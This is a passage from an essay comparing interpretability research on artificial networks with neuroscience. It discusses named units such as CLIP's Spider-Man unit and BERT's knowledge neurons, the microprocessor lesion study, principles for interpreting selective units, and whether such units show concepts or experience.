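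Another advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Unit 447 in one layer of Inception v1 is a car detector, and anyone can download the network and check. Nobody can record from the Jennifer Aniston cell again, because doctors remove the electrodes within a couple of weeks.

Even complete access has limits. Olah recommends feature visualisation for separating causes from coincidences, arguing that anything in the picture is there because it made the unit respond more. Olah adds a caveat about the extra constraints that make the pictures readable. Hu and colleagues cite later research in which such methods produced compelling pictures that were only weakly connected to the computation researchers wanted to explain.

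Researchers also can't run every possible experiment. The Transmitter's essay on borrowing reports that the number of interventions needed to fully understand a circuit can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every combination of 20 units would take about a million interventions, and doing the same for the 2,560 units in CLIP's last convolutional layer would take more than 10⁷⁷⁰. The essay also warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention wrongly ties a function to one part of a network.

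These results matter most to anyone who wants a complete explanation. A researcher can still test a narrower claim, such as that the snow unit helps a classifier recognise ski resorts, with a few experiments. The same limits apply at least as much to brains, which are harder to record and alter, so these results are no reason to rely on biology instead.

### Methods and warnings that carry over

Methods from neuroscience can be useful for studying artificial networks even if the field's findings don't apply to them. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods that both fields can use by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The top level concerns the problem a system solves, the middle one the representations and steps it uses, and the bottom one the physical or mathematical parts that implement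 them.

These levels help to locate the resemblance between a concept cell and CLIP's Spider-Man unit. The two are involved in different problems at the top level (memory and caption matching) and are different parts at the bottom level (a living cell and a weighted sum). They resemble each other only at the middle level, where they represent things in a similar way, though nobody has shown that they arrive at those representations by similar steps.

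Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists gradually learned to ask more of a selective cell than what it responds to. They draw up principles for interpretability researchers, who have followed much the same path from selective units to groups and directions. Underlying all of them is the warning that a conclusion depends partly on how researchers measured it. The figure of about four knowledge neurons per fact, for example, depended on the researchers' choice of threshold. The remaining principles each concern a gap between an observation and an explanation:

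1. The choice of what to study is a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective unit should check whether single units, directions or larger circuits best explain the behaviour.
2. A system may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers can tell what kind of thing a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise it.
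3. A part can matter without doing what its name suggests. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, so the change in output reflects their reaction as well as the loss. A claim about a part's role should therefore predict what else will change and what won't.
4. Knowing what each part does leaves open how the parts depend on one another.
5. A good explanation should survive a change of conditions, such as new random starting weights. If only a more general description survives, researchers should reconsider what they chose to study.

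For the fourth principle, Hu and colleagues give an example from a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. While a mouse waits to move, the activity of cells in both halves of the brain predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered, whereas when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So either half can hold the plan, and the intact half can restore it in the other.

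Neither experiment alone would have shown this. Researchers could use the same design on units that seem redundant, such as the 37 that match the concept "airplane", by silencing them one at a time and then together. This would not require assuming that units resemble mouse cells, because the mouse experiment shows how to tell redundancy from dependence, a distinction that applies to any system with parts.

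The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues accept that one study may address only some of them. The principles are still useful for checking particular claims. The knowledge-neuron experiments showed that BERT uses the chosen units, which partly meets the second principle. The claim has difficulty meeting the third because the same method also finds units for grammar.

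### The Donkey Kong transistor

The argument so far depends on the findings about brains being correct. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how well neuroscientists' methods work on a system people already understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari games console while it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

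Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of these 385 were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might announce a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game.

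Jonas and Kording also looked at what each transistor responded to. A few switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as a cell in the visual system might. But they knew from the chip's design that the ones they examined had no direct connection with that brightness. The relationship probably came from differences between stages of the game.

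Both results are relevant to named units in language models. Knowledge neurons got their name because they respond to sentences about a fact and because silencing them makes the model less likely to produce that fact. The transistor results show that a part can meet either of these standards and still be named for a role it doesn't have. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, makes a similar point. Its neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers already damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with display problems all have damage to the video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but is no closer to knowing how it works.

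Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from processors to brains, because brains are slower, far more parallel and products of evolution. They also tested only three games, and only while the games were starting up. Removing transistors might have revealed more if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, suggests why the chip is an unusually bad case for these methods. Engineers design each level of a computer separately and hide its workings from the others, so that the same program can run on different hardware. There is therefore no reason to expect one transistor to correspond to anything in a game. Brains and artificial networks learn through many small changes to their parts, guided by how well the whole performs. This may make the parts correspond more closely to things in the world,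 which would explain why researchers find Jennifer Aniston cells in brains and interpretable units in networks.

The explanation is plausible, though the post presents it as a guess. It supports the view that responses reveal more in a trained network than in a microprocessor. But the successes the post lists are mostly cases where researchers found something that tracks a person or a place, or steered behaviour by stimulating it. The post concedes that nobody has a thorough account of how either a brain or a language model produces its behaviour, which is the kind of knowledge needed to infer a unit's role from a cell's.

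Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their methods, but thinks artificial networks are better test subjects than a microprocessor. These networks share some basic properties with brains, and researchers don't know in advance how the networks work. Lindsay sees this as an advantage, because people who know the right answer can easily persuade themselves that their method found it. Researchers would instead use a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then test it with a new experiment.

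Such tests don't require networks and brains to work alike. A good method should show when two species solve the same task differently, and Lindsay sees no reason it couldn't do the same for a brain and a network. One familiar method has already done poorly in such tests. Neuroscientists long assumed that strongly selective cells were important for a region's function, but Lindsay cites work by Morcos and colleagues, among others, as evidence against this.

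Results from artificial networks weaken the support that brain findings can give to claims about units. If strong selectivity is a poor guide to importance in networks that researchers can test completely, it is risky to rely on it in the human hippocampus, which they can't test completely. Other evidence supports the claim that concept cells serve memory, but none of it comes from silencing those cells. An inference from concept cells to artificial units is even less certain, because it also depends on how similar the two are.

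### The same claims without the word

We can find out what "neuron" adds to a claim by removing the word. The claim about CLIP becomes "One channel in the last convolutional layer gives a high output for people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of Spider-Man, the written word 'spider', and spiders." This description fits every result that Goh and colleagues reported about the unit, and anyone can test it.

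The comparison with the brain can also be made without the word "neuron". In the interview, Olah said that multimodal neurons were something "previously only seen in humans". Without the word, this means that researchers had found parts of human brains that respond to a person's face and written name, and then found parts of an artificial network that respond similarly. The word adds the suggestion that the two parts are the same kind of thing, which the experiments did not test.

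The knowledge-neuron claim loses more when it is reworded: "Setting about four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward activations to zero lowers the probability of the correct word by 29% on average." This still describes a real effect, but it no longer locates the fact in those activations. Most of that impression came from the word "knowledge", which the experiments on grammar had already made doubtful. "Neuron" added to it by making the activations sound like separate objects that could each hold something, as people imagine a brain cell holding a memory.

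Other terms would give a different impression. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program and interpretability to reverse engineering. In these terms, the knowledge-neuron experiment sets a few of a program's intermediate values to zero and makes its output worse. A programmer would be unlikely to conclude that those values store the fact, since an error in almost any step of a calculation can make the answer wrong.

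But comparing a network to a program can mislead too. Programmers usually divide a program into parts with separate purposes, and nobody divided BERT this way. If the reply to Jonas and Kording is right, a trained network differs from an engineered computer in this respect. Stating what somebody measured is therefore more useful than replacing one metaphor with another.

Researchers can do that without giving up every term from psychology. Coelho Mollo (2026) announced a paper that argues for cautiously applying research on classifying mental capacities to deep networks, to connect benchmark scores with studies of the networks' inner workings. Terms such as "memory" could be useful there if researchers specify which abilities a network must show and which internal changes should affect them. "Neuron" is less useful for this purpose because it names a part without specifying its function.

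### Concepts and experience

The human findings give very little support to treating a unit like a concept cell as a sign that an artificial network has concepts, or even experiences. The patients' concepts and experiences were never in question. They could recognise Halle Berry, read her name and talk about her. Researchers looked for cells that responded to a concept the patients already had, and did not infer the concept from the cells.

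In an artificial network, by contrast, the unit is supposed to be the evidence for the concept, and researchers have no patient to question. They therefore have to define "concept" in a way they can test, as Freiesleben does. A network could meet his definition whether or not its units resembled biological neurons.

Under a more demanding definition, having a concept would also depend on what else the network can do with it. When patients had to decide which of two things was bigger, some cells that responded to a tie fired again while a strawberry was on the screen, as if the patients were keeping the tie in mind. If a network used one representation for recognising, comparing and drawing conclusions, that would be stronger evidence that it has a concept than a striking set of pictures is. Failures also matter, since a model that labels a meerkat "iPod" because someone wrote the word on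 the picture is missing part of what people understand by an iPod.

The case for experience is even weaker. The activity of some concept cells matched which person a patient reported seeing in an ambiguous face, but this connects the cells with experience only because researchers accept that the patient had an experience to report. If the activity of a unit in CLIP matched the model's choice of caption for an ambiguous picture, the natural conclusion would be that the unit is closely connected with that choice.

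Even in humans, the firing of concept cells is a poor test of experience. H.M. could still recognise things without the brain region that contains these cells. Concept cells also fire during deep sleep, when their activity alone can hardly show that the sleeper is consciously thinking of someone. So finding an artificial unit that responds exactly as a concept cell does would tell us little about experience.

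The differences between units and cells also don't settle whether an artificial network understands anything. Cobb told Quanta Magazine that AI algorithms "do not understand anything", and that even a maggot knows about the outside world in a way that no computer does. He may be right, but this doesn't follow from the difference in wiring alone. He would also need to show that the missing biology is necessary for understanding.

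*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* leaves open whether people will eventually need to extend moral consideration to artificial networks. To answer that, researchers would need a theory of what produces experience and a way to check whether a whole network meets the theory's conditions. A unit that responds to Spider-Man would be relevant only if the theory explained why such responses matter.
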